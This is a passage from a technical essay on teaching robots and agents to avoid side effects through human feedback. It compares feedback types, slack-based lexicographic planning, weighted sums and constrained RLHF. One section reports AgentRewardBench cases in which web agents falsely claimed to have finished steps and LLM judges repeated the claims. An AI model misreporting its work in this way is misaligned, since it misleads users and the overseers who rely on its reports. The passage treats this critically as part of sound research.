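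The researchers found no significant difference in workload between reporting progress and giving general scores. People took about 22 minutes to report progress on ten points in each of three simple tasks, and about 23 minutes to give general scores. But each group answered only one kind of question, so we don't know how much effort it takes to answer both.

### Whether the answers are independent

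Asking separately about task success and side effects helps only if people judge the two separately. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that when officers rated soldiers on several qualities, their ratings were too closely correlated to be independent judgements. Officers who thought well of a soldier in general tended to rate all his qualities highly, which psychologists call the halo effect.

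An owner annoyed by a slow trip might likewise exaggerate the damage. Suppose the owner reports the dirt on each route as a number, and a quarter of the trip's length leaks into the answer:

| Route | Steps | Actual dirt | Reported dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 10.5 |
| B | 14 | 0 | 3.5 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 5 |

The robot now wrongly believes that B and C do some damage, but these answers are still far more useful than a single signal. If a bookcase blocks B and the owner is in no hurry, the robot compares 10.5 with 5 and correctly chooses C, which it would not do from the totals alone.

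The error is also small enough to be harmless in the later errand from the first section, where the direct route took 6 steps across C's stretch of bare floor and the detour took 13. With a false penalty of 5, the robot scores the direct route at 11 and takes it. It would prefer the detour if more than 35% of the trip's length leaked into the answers. The closer the scores of a robot's options, the more independence it needs.

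The designer can calculate the size of the leak from B and C, two routes known to be clean. They differ by 6 steps and their reported dirt differs by 1.5, so each step adds 0.25. Subtracting 2.5 from A's reported 10.5 gives the correct 8. This works only if each step adds the same amount on every route, and real people will not be perfectly consistent.

Agreement between raters can't detect the halo effect, because two people whose answers follow the same overall impression will agree on every question. So the figures from *Safe RLHF* show that separate labels are more consistent, but not that they are independent. Correlated answers don't prove a halo effect either. In Ji and colleagues' dataset, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime correlated at 0.55, which they attribute to real overlap between the two.

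Whatever its cause, the correlation gives the learner less information for telling the two qualities apart. By the formula in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, even a correlation of 0.5 means that two qualities favour different options in a third of comparisons instead of half. The halo effect could therefore hide trade-offs that exist in the room.

The best evidence that people can answer the two questions separately comes from another study by Yu and colleagues. They asked 40 passers-by in a university building to control a robot arm that poured a topping on ice cream. Each person then watched a replay of their own attempt and, at each of ten pauses, gave both a progress figure and a general score. The two clearly differed in their spread across participants, which averaged 11.6 for progress and 25.5 for the general score. Progress also correlated more strongly with a reward function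 that the researchers had fitted to the demonstrations, with an average correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.19 for the general score.

If people had turned one overall impression into two numbers, both numbers would have tracked the reward function about equally well. The experimenter explained both questions again at every pause and randomized their order, which probably helped people answer them separately. The study did not ask about damage, which may be harder to separate from general annoyance.

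### Which question comes first

The order of the questions can affect the answers that both people and language models give. In *AgentRewardBench*, the judges answered the question about success first. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) put that question last. Their judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, first assesses whether the agent repeated actions without making progress, then whether it caused side effects and how efficient it was.

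The researchers' reason for this order is confirmation bias. A judge that starts by declaring success may overlook problems afterwards, whereas one that has already listed the problems has to take them into account. This is plausible because each answer a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next. But the paper doesn't measure the effect of question order. Its ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time, cover the judge, its instructions and the training data.

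Asking about damage first might also mix the two channels again. A judge who has just written that the robot dirtied the rug may then answer that it failed at its job, even though the box arrived on time. Disapproval of the dirt would then affect both answers. To keep the answers independent, a designer can ask a model each question in a fresh conversation, though the model must then read the whole record twice. With human judges, the designer can vary the order and check whether they rate task success lower when the question about damage comes first.

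Lù and Reddy instead used the answers to choose training data. They had Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 web tasks, then trained a much smaller model on the 2,322 runs that the judge passed. The small model completed 41.5% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 37.0% when they trained it on all the runs.

A run had to pass only the question about success. The judge's answer about side effects could influence that verdict but had no effect of its own, so a run that completed the task and did some damage could still become an example for the small model to imitate. The same thing would happen if the owner answered both questions and the robot kept only the first answer.

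For each task, the judge also received a hint describing what success would look like, such as a visible comment on a forum page. When the researchers removed the hints, the judge changed its verdict on 21.3% of the runs. So even a plain question about success is ambiguous unless somebody specifies what counts as success. For the rug, the question could be "Is the box at the goal, and did it take 15 steps or fewer?" This leaves little room for the dirt to affect the answer.

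### Reasons in the person's own words

A third option is to let people say what was wrong. Sumers and colleagues' method turns a comment into a judgement of the features it mentions, so "You've ruined the rug" would count against the rug but not the steps. A comment can also report something that neither fixed question covers, such as a frightened cat.

Omissions from a comment are harder to interpret. Suppose a fourth route, D, crosses the rug and also takes 20 steps, and the owner writes only about the rug because it is the worse fault. A learner that treats everything unmentioned as acceptable would wrongly conclude that the owner doesn't mind 20 steps. The learner should instead treat silence about the time as missing information. With two fixed questions, the owner would have had to report both faults.

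People also often give no reason, as the teachers in Sumers and colleagues' experiment showed. A robot that asks "What was wrong?" after a disapproval would probably get more reasons than one that waits for them, but it would still need a way to handle answers that don't give one, such as "That was terrible."

Current language models make such comments much easier to process. A designer can ask one to label each complaint "task", "side effect", "both" or "unclear", much as *From Weights to Words* uses language models to condense people's reasons.

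The errors in *AgentRewardBench* show why we should be careful about what else the model sees. The judges read the agent's own explanation of each step and often treated it as accurate. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the basket but never paid, and the judge reported that the agent had bought it. In another, after several failed attempts to apply a search filter, the agent claimed to have applied it, and the judge repeated the claim.

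A model that sorts the owner's complaints could make the same mistake. If the owner writes "What a mess" and the robot has logged an uneventful crossing of the room, the model might attribute the complaint to the wandering route. Lù and colleagues found that judges without screenshots were particularly prone to this because they couldn't check the agent's account. It would be safer to give the model the owner's words and pictures of the room, without the robot's description of its own work. If the words could refer to either fault, the robot can ask the owner which one they meant.

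## Learning a side-effect penalty and limiting what it may cost the task

After the owner has answered questions about damage, the robot still has to turn the answers into a route. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, proposed a method for this, and the 2022 article with the box and the rug gives the full version. It has three steps:

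1. The robot collects feedback about side effects.
2. It fits a function that predicts the penalty for actions nobody has judged.
3. It plans again, putting the task first and side effects second, but accepts a limited loss on the task if this prevents damage.

The limit in step 3 is the slack. The method is meant for side effects that are unwelcome but tolerable. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that an action in a given state either always causes the side effect or never does, that the damage appears immediately, and that it doesn't stop the robot from completing its task. They add that if side effects were dangerous, the robot might have to put avoiding them first.

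### What the robot learns from each kind of feedback

In an approval query, the robot picks a state and an action at random, never repeating a pair, and asks whether the action is acceptable. It records approval as a penalty of 0 and disapproval as the fixed penalty *k*, so it learns whether the owner minds an action but not how much.

The result depends on whether the owner is a strict judge, who rejects every side effect, or a lenient one. Suppose there is also a 13-step route across a washable mat, which the owner counts as 2 when it is dirty. The robot may lose up to four steps to avoid damage, which rules out route C, and *k* is 8. It then chooses as follows:

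| Owner | Route B open | Route B blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | B, clean | A, across the rug |
| Lenient | across the mat | across the mat |

The strict owner's answers give the rug and the mat the same penalty. This does no harm while B is open, but once the bookcase blocks B, the two dirty routes have equal penalties, so the robot takes the shorter one. The lenient owner's answers give the mat no penalty, so the robot crosses it even when a clean route is only one step longer.

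People may also find it hard to judge actions in isolation, because a single push reveals little about where the robot is going. When giving corrections, the owner watches the robot carry out its usual plan. If the robot does something unacceptable, the owner stops it and names an acceptable action, or the least harmful one if every action does damage. The robot then treats all other actions in that state as unacceptable. If the owner doesn't step in, the robot treats its own action as acceptable.

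One correction therefore labels every action the robot could have taken, but some of the labels may be wrong. If the owner stops the robot on its way to A and points to B, the robot also gives C the penalty *k*, although C is clean. To give corrections, the owner has to watch the whole time.

The demonstration-mismatch rule needs less supervision. The owner does the whole job a few times, and the robot compares each of the owner's actions with what it would have done in the same state. The robot gives its own action a penalty of *k* if the two differ and 0 if they agree. It uses the demonstrations only to find side effects and doesn't copy the owner.

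When an owner demonstrates B, the robot learns to avoid A. That lesson can be correct, but the robot learns the same thing from an owner who takes B out of habit while the rug is at the cleaner's. It also learns nothing about parts of the room the owner never visits.

The robot can also learn without the owner by trying actions in a simulator. It follows its usual plan but sometimes takes a random action, and the simulator returns the penalty. This saves the owner time, but a designer has to choose the penalties and build them into the simulator.

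Whatever the source of the labels, the robot then fits a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In the box-pushing experiments, the forest's only inputs were whether the robot was pushing the box and the type of surface it was on. With three types of surface, there were only six possible combinations. The robot can therefore apply a complaint about one corner of a rug to every similar surface in the house, but the penalty is also much easier to learn than it would be in a real home.

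### Planning within the slack

To choose its actions, the robot uses a lexicographic Markov decision process, which puts several reward functions in a fixed order of importance. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced the version with slack and tested it on semi-autonomous driving. For the robot with the box, the task reward comes first and the side-effect penalty second. In each state, the robot keeps every action *a* for which

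max *Q*₁(*s*, *a′*) − *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) ≤ η, with η = (1 − γ)δ

*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) is the expected total task reward if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and then does the task as well as it can. The maximum is over all actions *a′* available in that state. δ is the slack, the loss the robot may accept over the whole job, and γ is the discount rate. From the actions that remain, the robot picks the one with the lowest expected total penalty.

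The factor 1 − γ turns a limit on the whole job into a limit on each decision. If the robot gave up η at every step for ever, its total loss would be

η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ) = δ

The robot can therefore accept any number of these small losses without exceeding the slack.

The rule is much stricter when the whole loss comes from one decision. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a γ of 0.95, so a slack of 4 makes η only 0.2. Taken literally, the rule would stop the robot from turning towards B at a fork where that choice costs four steps, even though the slack is supposed to allow four. Treating each route as a single action avoids the problem. Nothing follows the choice, so γ can be 0 and η equals the full slack:

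| Slack in steps | Routes the robot keeps | Route it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | A | A, across the rug |
| 4 to 9 | A and B | B |
| 10 or more | A, B and C | B |

In the last row, B and C have the same penalty, and the robot breaks the tie in favour of the shorter route.

Saisubramanian and colleagues prefer this rule to a weighted sum partly because it limits the loss on the task. With a slack of 4, the trip takes at most 14 steps, whatever the robot has learned about side effects. This holds only if the robot's model of the task is right.

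### The smallest slack that saves the rug

The owner can choose the slack, but Saisubramanian and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds the smallest slack needed to avoid side effects altogether. It calculates the best expected task reward, disables every action that causes a side effect, and calculates the best reward again. The slack is the difference between the two. With all the routes available, the best is A, at 10 steps. Without A, the best is B, at 14:

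δ = |−10 − (−14)| = 4

If the bookcase blocked B, the best clean route would be C and the slack would be 10. If the rug covered the whole floor, the algorithm would find no clean route and return infinity. The owner would have to set the slack themselves in that case, or if the algorithm returned a slack larger than they could tolerate.

The algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids all damage, but it doesn't check whether avoiding the damage is worth the extra steps. Suppose route B left a faint mark that the owner considered as bad as one extra step. The smallest slack that avoids all damage would then be 10, and the robot would take C, which is six steps longer than B. The owner would prefer B, because its total is 15 (14 steps plus 1 for the mark) and C's is 20.

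Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their planner will use up all its slack even for a tiny improvement. They suggest that the algorithm could instead show the owner results for several slack values. For the room with the rug, the owner could choose between a dirty rug in 10 steps, a faint mark in 14 and a spotless floor in 20.

### Results from two simulated worlds

The experiments used two simulated worlds, each with five layouts on a 15 × 15 grid. One was the box-pushing world. In the other, a car drove to a destination, and each move carried a task penalty of 2 at low speed or 1 at high speed. Driving fast through a puddle splashed water, which carried a side-effect penalty of 10 if pedestrians were nearby and 5 if not. The researchers averaged the results over 100 trials and allowed up to 7,000 queries.

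When the robot could complete the task without damage, the types of feedback compared as follows:

| Feedback | Effect on side effects |
|---|---|
| Corrections | large reduction with few samples |
| Exact penalties for random actions | large reduction with 500 queries |
| Strict approval | large reduction with 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | less effective, because the robot didn't learn about mild damage |
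| Demonstration mismatch | better than no feedback, but more data didn't always help |

Exact penalties are mainly an ideal for comparison, since few owners could give a precise number for a randomly chosen push. Strict approval did well with much less information per answer. Learning in the simulator also worked, and it made little difference whether the robot tried a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time.

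The researchers then made box-pushing layouts in which every route did some damage. Their algorithm can't give a finite slack for these, so they set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost. Strict approval now did worse because it treats mild and severe damage alike, as it did with the mat and the rug when B was blocked, but demonstration mismatch did as well as the other methods.

The researchers chose 15% because avoiding all damage in the earlier layouts usually required no more slack than that. It would be a poor default for the room with the rug, where 15% of route A is 1.5 steps and going round the rug adds four steps.

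They also tried slacks from 40% to 100% of the calculated minimum. Damage tended to fall as the slack grew, while task performance changed only slightly, so the robot could usually avoid damage in these worlds without doing the task much worse.

Another comparison used a weighted sum, adapted from a method by Krakovna and colleagues, in which the robot maximised the task reward minus β times the penalty. The researchers tried values of β between 0.1 and 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training. The weighted sum did poorly with a learned penalty, however many queries the robot made. It did much better with a perfect penalty, sometimes about as well as a robot that knew all the side effects in advance and avoided them.

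The rug example suggests why errors in the penalty might matter so much. With β at 0.8, the robot takes the four extra steps to go round only if it puts the penalty above 5. If it underestimates the penalty as 4, the weighted sum is 10 + 3.2 = 13.2 for A and 14 for B, so the robot crosses the rug. A robot with a priority order and a slack of 4 would still choose B, because it needs to know only that A does more damage.

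The comparison also favoured the priority order. When a clean route existed, the researchers gave the robot as much slack as that route required, but they didn't raise the weight β above 0.9. A higher weight might have compensated for some of the errors in the learned penalty.

### When the robot cannot tell surfaces apart

The robot can learn to avoid damage only if its description of a state includes whatever the damage depends on. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) states this as an assumption. In the 2022 article, the box-pushing robot became worse at avoiding damage when the researchers removed the surface type from its state description, and so did the car when they removed puddles and pedestrians.

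In the room with the rug, this omission would make the route across the rug seem less harmful than the route that avoids it. Suppose route A takes two pushes across the rug, each with a penalty of 4, and eight across bare floor, while route B takes 14 pushes across bare floor. A robot that can't tell the surfaces apart spreads the total penalty of 8 evenly over all 24 pushes, or 0.33 each. It then gives A a penalty of 3.3 and B a penalty of 4.7. The robot learns to prefer A because it is shorter, even though every complaint was about the rug.

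A side effect can also depend on what happened earlier. If the box dirties the rug only after passing through a puddle by the door, the surface type isn't enough to predict the dirt. *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy* (Saisubramanian, 2024) describes later work that handles such cases with a finite state machine, which can track relevant earlier events.

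The owner can also change the room instead of the robot. For example, a protective sheet over the rug would let the robot take A in 10 steps without dirtying anything. In the 2022 article's box-pushing experiments, a simulated designer chose among 24 such changes after watching the robot's usual trips. The designer needed to watch at most five trips to find a change that prevented damage. Learning from feedback failed in this test, but the researchers had given the robot no slack and no information about the surface.

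### What happens when the owner is also in a hurry

Saisubramanian and colleagues are right that separate functions protect the task model. The robot still counts 10 steps for A, 14 for B and 20 for C, however many complaints it receives. But the separation doesn't protect the penalty, because the robot adds every complaint to it, including complaints about the task.

Suppose the owner is in a hurry and rejects any route longer than 12 steps, as well as any route that dirties the rug. The robot sets *k* at 8:

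| Route | Steps | Why the owner rejects it | Actual penalty | Learned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, across the rug | 10 | the rug | 8 | 8 |
| B, round the rug | 14 | the time | 0 | 8 |
| C, wandering | 20 | the time | 0 | 8 |

With a slack of 4, the robot keeps A and B. They have the same learned penalty, so it breaks the tie in favour of the task and returns to the rug. The owner likes none of the routes, but B's total of 14 is better than A's 18. The robot would have crossed the rug if the owner had said nothing, so the three complaints have not changed its behaviour.

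More slack doesn't help. With a slack of 10, the robot also considers C, which has the same learned penalty as A but takes twice as long. The algorithm for finding the smallest slack also fails. It disables all three routes, finds no way to the goal and returns infinity, as if every route did damage. The slack limits the robot's loss on the task, which is zero here, but not the damage it does.

A robot that learns from individual pushes can tolerate some complaints about the task. Suppose again that A has two pushes across the rug and eight across bare floor, and set *k* at 4. The owner rejects every push across the rug and a share *q* of the pushes across bare floor, because they are too slow. The robot can't tell which bare-floor pushes were slow, so it learns an average penalty of 4*q* for each:

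Penalty for A = 2 · 4 + 8 · 4*q* = 8 + 32*q*

Penalty for B = 14 · 4*q* = 56*q*

B has the lower penalty only if *q* is less than one third. Above that, the robot goes back to the rug.

Approval queries could easily produce that many complaints about the task, because the robot asks about random actions. If the goal is diagonally across an open grid, two of the four moves take the box further away, so an owner who rejects every push in the wrong direction rejects half of the pushes across bare floor. The learned penalties are then 24 for A and 28 for B, so the robot crosses the rug.

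Corrections are less likely to cause this problem, because the owner watches the robot follow its best plan for the task. If that plan really is the best, an interruption is probably about damage. In their 2020 extended abstract, Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the best policy in the robot's own model is also the best for the task in the real environment. This assumption isn't enough for approval queries, because many of the random actions are bad for the task even when the model is right.

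Separating the functions keeps feedback from damaging the task model, but another drawback is that feedback also can't correct the model when it is wrong. For example, the robot can't use an owner's complaint about the pauses on route C to correct the task reward, even though the complaint identifies a real fault in it.

None of the simulated experiments tested an owner who complains about both the task and side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues recognise that real people respond slowly and don't always give accurate feedback, but leave this problem to future work. Their results therefore show how well the method learns from clean labels, but not how much mixed disapproval it can tolerate.

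The owner would notice only that the rug was dirty again. Saisubramanian points out that it is hard to tell whether unwanted behaviour comes from a mistake in learning or in planning. Here, the owner could check by raising the slack to 10. If the robot has learned the right penalties and only lacked slack, it will now take B. If it still crosses the rug, the learned penalties are wrong.

The same overview describes a method in which a robot learning from demonstrations explains what it has learned so far, and a person checks the explanation. If the robot reported a damage penalty of 8 for B, the owner could reply that B is clean. The designer could also reduce the problem earlier by asking only about damage, or by giving less weight to disapproval of actions that the task reward already rates poorly.

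### Letting the robot choose how to ask

Each type of feedback has different weaknesses, so combining several may be better. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the robot choose which states to ask about and what kind of feedback to request. The options include approval, corrections, demonstrations, comparisons of two actions, and recordings of where the person is looking.

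The person can also add a severity rating to an approval or a correction. If an owner marks damage to the rug as severe and damage to the mat as mild, the robot learns a separate penalty for each, so the owner doesn't have to be uniformly strict or lenient. Rating severity takes the person more effort, so the robot should ask for it only where it is likely to be useful.

The robot first groups similar states together. In a simulated city, for example, the groups could be concrete, grass, and grass with puddles. It asks more questions in the groups where recent answers differed most from its predictions. The measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

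*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *s*) · log(*p*(*a* | *s*) / *q*(*a* | *s*))

The sum is over the actions *a* in a state *s*. *p* represents the severity labels from the feedback so far, and *q* the labels the robot predicted before the latest answers. If the two match, the divergence is zero. In the room with the rug, the robot would ask less about bare floor once its predictions there were correct, and more about the rug. It still asks about at least one state in each group, in case it has missed something.

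The robot then chooses the type of feedback based on how informative each type has been, how likely the person is to provide it and how much effort it requires. It also gives a bonus to types it has rarely used, so that it doesn't settle on one too early. An expert has to specify the person's preferences in advance, or the robot has to learn them from earlier interactions.

Anand and Saisubramanian tested this in four simulated worlds. In each world, the adaptive robot caused about the same amount of damage as the best alternative, or less. The alternatives included always choosing the type of feedback that took the person the least effort and always choosing the type the person was most likely to give.

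When the robot used only one type of feedback, corrections prevented damage with the fewest samples. Approval needed more samples, and adding severities made little difference. Combining corrections with approval, with or without severities, improved the results considerably.

In the box-pushing world, the robot caused less damage with a small budget when demonstrations came before corrections, but in a room with vases it did better when demonstrations came afterwards. A designer would find it hard to know the right order in advance, which supports letting the robot adapt.

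Unlike the earlier method, the adaptive robot doesn't plan with a priority order and slack. It adds the task reward and the penalty together with equal weights, so nothing directly limits the loss on the task. The average task costs in three of the worlds show how much this can matter:

| World | Ignores side effects | Adaptive feedback | Knows the true penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| City navigation | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
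| Room with vases | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Box-pushing | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |

Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their approach reduces damage without substantially affecting the task. That is reasonable for box-pushing, where the task's cost rose by 16%. But in the room with vases it rose by 75%, compared with 51% for a robot that knew the true penalties. An owner might accept that increase to keep the vases unbroken, but a slack would have let them set the limit themselves.

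In the fourth world, the Atari game Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road without being hit by cars. Each collision pushes the chicken back, so avoiding collisions also helps with the task. The average cost fell from about 61,700 for a player that ignored collisions to about 1,700 with adaptive feedback. This is a good result, but we can learn little from it about situations like the rug, where preventing damage takes extra time.

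These experiments don't test mixed disapproval either, because Anand and Saisubramanian assume that human feedback is accurate. The comparisons come closest to testing it. The simulated person picks the safer of two actions, or one at random if both are safe, and the robot always labels the other action unacceptable. Comparing B with C would therefore wrongly penalize one of two clean routes.

Comparisons prevented less damage on their own than when combined with corrections, so the robot can cope with some false labels if it also gets better information. But random mistakes are easier to correct than consistent ones. A person choosing at random between B and C would reject each about half the time, whereas an owner in a hurry would choose A over B every time and teach the robot that the clean route does more damage than the dirty one.

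The journal version of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, by Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues, adds a user study with a physical robot and reports that adaptive feedback was practical and effective. Users may disapprove of a robot because it is slow, even when the researchers want feedback only about damage. A study could measure how often complaints about the task end up in the side-effect penalty by asking people why they disapproved each time, but training the robot without those reasons.

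## Weighted sums, constraints and priority orders compared

Suppose the robot has learned the task reward and the side-effect penalty separately, and got both right. Let *R*(*x*) be the task reward of route *x*, which is its number of steps with a minus sign, and *P*(*x*) its penalty. The robot can then choose a route by one of these rules:

| Rule | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | maximises *R*(*x*) − *w* · *P*(*x*), where *w* is the weight |
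| Constraint | maximises *R*(*x*) among routes with *P*(*x*) ≤ *d*, where *d* is the limit |
| Task first, with slack | minimises *P*(*x*) among routes with *R*(*x*) ≥ max *R* − δ, where δ is the slack |
| Side effects first | maximises *R*(*x*) among the routes with the lowest *P*(*x*) |

The constraint caps the damage and then saves time within that cap, while the task-first rule reduces the damage only after capping the lost time. Putting side effects first is the same as setting the constraint's limit to the lowest penalty possible in the room.

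### Four rules on three floors

Suppose the owner's house has three floors, each with a rug. On every floor, route A takes 10 steps and has a penalty of 8. The first floor also has route B, a clean detour of 14 steps. On the second floor, the only clean detour is route C, which takes 20 steps. On the third floor, the rug reaches from wall to wall, but route E crosses only its fringe and takes 15 steps, with a penalty of 2.

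| Rule | First floor | Second floor | Third floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner wants | B (14, against 18 for A) | A (18, against 20 for C) | E (17, against 18 for A) |
| Weighted sum, weight 1 | B | A | E |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.4 | A | A | A |
| Task first, slack 4 | B | A | A |
| Constraint, limit 0 | B | C | no solution |
| Side effects first | B | C | E |

The weighted sum with a weight of 1 gets every floor right, but this comparison favours it because the owner's total is a weighted sum with the same weight. Any weight between about 0.84 and 1.24 gives the same three routes.

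A slack of 5 to 9 steps would also get all three floors right, but no limit on the penalty would. A limit below 8 forces the robot to take C on the second floor, and a limit of 8 or more lets it take A on the first. The constraint fails because it applies the same limit however many steps a clean route takes.

The task-first rule has the opposite problem. If the rug on the first floor were a washable mat with a penalty of 2, the owner would want the robot to cross it, for a total of 12. A robot with a slack of 5 would still go round, because it avoids any damage it can within its slack. If the second floor had an antique carpet with a penalty of 500, the same robot would drive across it to save ten steps.

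The weighted sum balances the lost time against the damage well if the weight and the penalty are right, and badly otherwise. It doesn't directly limit either one.

### Whether one number is enough

The weighted sum combines two concerns into one number, and researchers disagree about whether one number is always enough. *Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows that the reward they meant was scalar, a single number rather than a list. Silver and colleagues wrote that such a reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases that a general solution would also cover.

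Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar is the special case, since it is a list with one entry. They accept that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but they point out that a weighted sum can't reach every sensible compromise. Suppose the second floor also had route F, which clips a corner of the rug, takes 16 steps and has a penalty of 4:

| Route | Steps | Penalty | Total with weight *w* |
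|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 10 + 8*w* |
| F | 16 | 4 | 16 + 4*w* |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 |

F beats A only if *w* is above 1.5, and it beats C only if *w* is below 1, so the robot won't choose F at any weight. An owner who would accept a dirty corner but nothing worse would want F. The robot would choose F with a limit of 4 on each trip's penalty, or with a slack of 6.

A weighted sum with a fixed weight also can't reproduce a strict priority in every house. A weight of 2 gives the same routes as side-effects-first on all three floors, but if the only clean detour were 20 steps longer than A, the weight would have to be above 2.5. For any weight, a long enough detour would require a higher one.

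Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate objectives help when priorities change, as they did when the owner swapped the rug for a washable mat. They say animals also have distinct systems for pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours or days. They add that even if a scalar reward could produce artificial general intelligence, it would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

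The argument about change is strong, but it applies to what the robot learns from rather than to the weighted sum as a rule for choosing. A robot can learn time and dirt separately and still add them up when it chooses. Route F and the strict priority do count against adding, but only if the owner's wishes don't follow a fixed exchange rate.

### When there is no exchange rate

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out which preferences call for a strict priority. They start from the expected utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which deals with choices between gambles and has four axioms:

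1. Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
2. Transitivity: if *p* is at least as good as *q*, and *q* as *r*, then *p* is at least as good as *r*.
3. Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if *q* lies between *p* and *r*, some mixture of *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*.

A person who satisfies all four chooses as if maximising the average of a single number. The owner of the rug satisfies them if they judge gambles by their average total. Their totals are 14 for B, 18 for A and 20 for C. A gamble with one chance in three of B and two in three of C averages 18, so it is as good as A.

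Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity, the other three axioms still allow a utility, but it may be a list of numbers that the person compares in order, looking at the next number only if the earlier ones are equal. His theorem doesn't specify the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues get a list of two by adding an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it.

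An owner might accept any number of extra steps to avoid a risk of fire, though not to avoid dirt on a rug. Suppose route A passes a candle, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the box knocks it over and burns the house down. An owner who follows Safety First would prefer any route without that risk, even one that takes 10,000 steps. No mixture involving the fire is exactly as good as C, so continuity fails. The owner compares routes by the probability of avoiding a fire, and considers the steps only if those probabilities are equal.

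The paper then extends the result to sequences of decisions, assuming that past events don't affect what the person wants next. It proves that if the number of states is finite and later rewards count for less, a robot with such preferences has a policy that is best from every starting point and never needs to randomise. Such a policy doesn't always exist when the robot has to satisfy constraints.

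Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a strict priority suits only objectives that people can't trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They also note that a simple scalar reward may be enough if the environment is known and fixed, as it was when a weight of 2 worked on all three floors. Most owners light candles, which suggests they accept a small risk of fire for a small benefit. If every route carried a slightly different risk, a strict priority would decide nearly every choice on risk alone, and the number of steps would rarely matter.

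### How a constraint sets its own price

A robot can enforce a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works like a weight that the robot adjusts for itself:

*L*(*x*, λ) = *R*(*x*) − λ · (*P*(*x*) − *d*)

The robot takes the route with the highest *L*, then updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, old λ + α · (*P*(*x*) − *d*))

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. If the trip did more damage than the limit *d* allows, λ rises and damage counts for more next time. If it did less, λ falls.

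The limit is 0, α is 0.05 and λ starts at 0. Each time the robot crosses the rug, λ rises by 0.4. On the first floor, the robot crosses twice, which raises λ to 0.8. The rug then counts as 6.4 steps, so the robot switches to B and λ stays at 0.8. On the second floor, the robot crosses four times, which raises λ to 1.6, and then switches to C.

On the third floor, no route meets the limit. The robot crosses with A three times and then switches to E, but E's penalty of 2 still adds 0.1 to λ on every trip. If a multiplier never stops rising, that is a useful sign that the limit can't be met.

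A limit above zero leads to stranger behaviour. With a limit of 4 on the first floor, λ soon alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, and the robot alternates between routes A and B. It averages 12 steps and a penalty of 4 per trip, which meets the limit exactly, but the owner finds a dirty rug after every other trip. The multiplier stays around 0.5 because, at that value, the steps saved by the shorter route exactly offset its larger penalty.

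This is why the best policy under a constraint may have to randomise. Alternating would also beat a route F, if the second floor had one, because taking A on half the trips and C on the other half averages 15 steps with the same penalty of 4. The robot would choose F only if the limit applied to every trip.

### Limits on the average and on every answer

A language model can similarly meet a limit on average cost while still giving unsafe answers. *Safe RLHF*, which trained a chatbot on separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, used a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem safety compensation. Any answer with a cost above zero is unsafe, but if one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is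 −2.5 and the model meets the limit.

Their remedy is to set negative costs to zero before averaging. Without a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, the goal is to maximise the average of

*R*(*x*, *y*) − λ · max(*C*(*x*, *y*), 0)

where *C* is the cost of answer *y* to prompt *x*. A very safe answer now earns no credit that could pay for an unsafe one. In training, safe answers affect only helpfulness, while unsafe ones affect both helpfulness and cost. The weight λ rises with every violation and never falls, although the researchers cap it to keep it under control.

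They tested this on a model whose average cost already met the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint made it no safer, but training with the rectified cost did. They also compared complete methods, including SACPO, which trains on safety and helpfulness preferences one after the other:

| Starting model | Method | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
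|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | rectified cost | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | none | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | rectified cost | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

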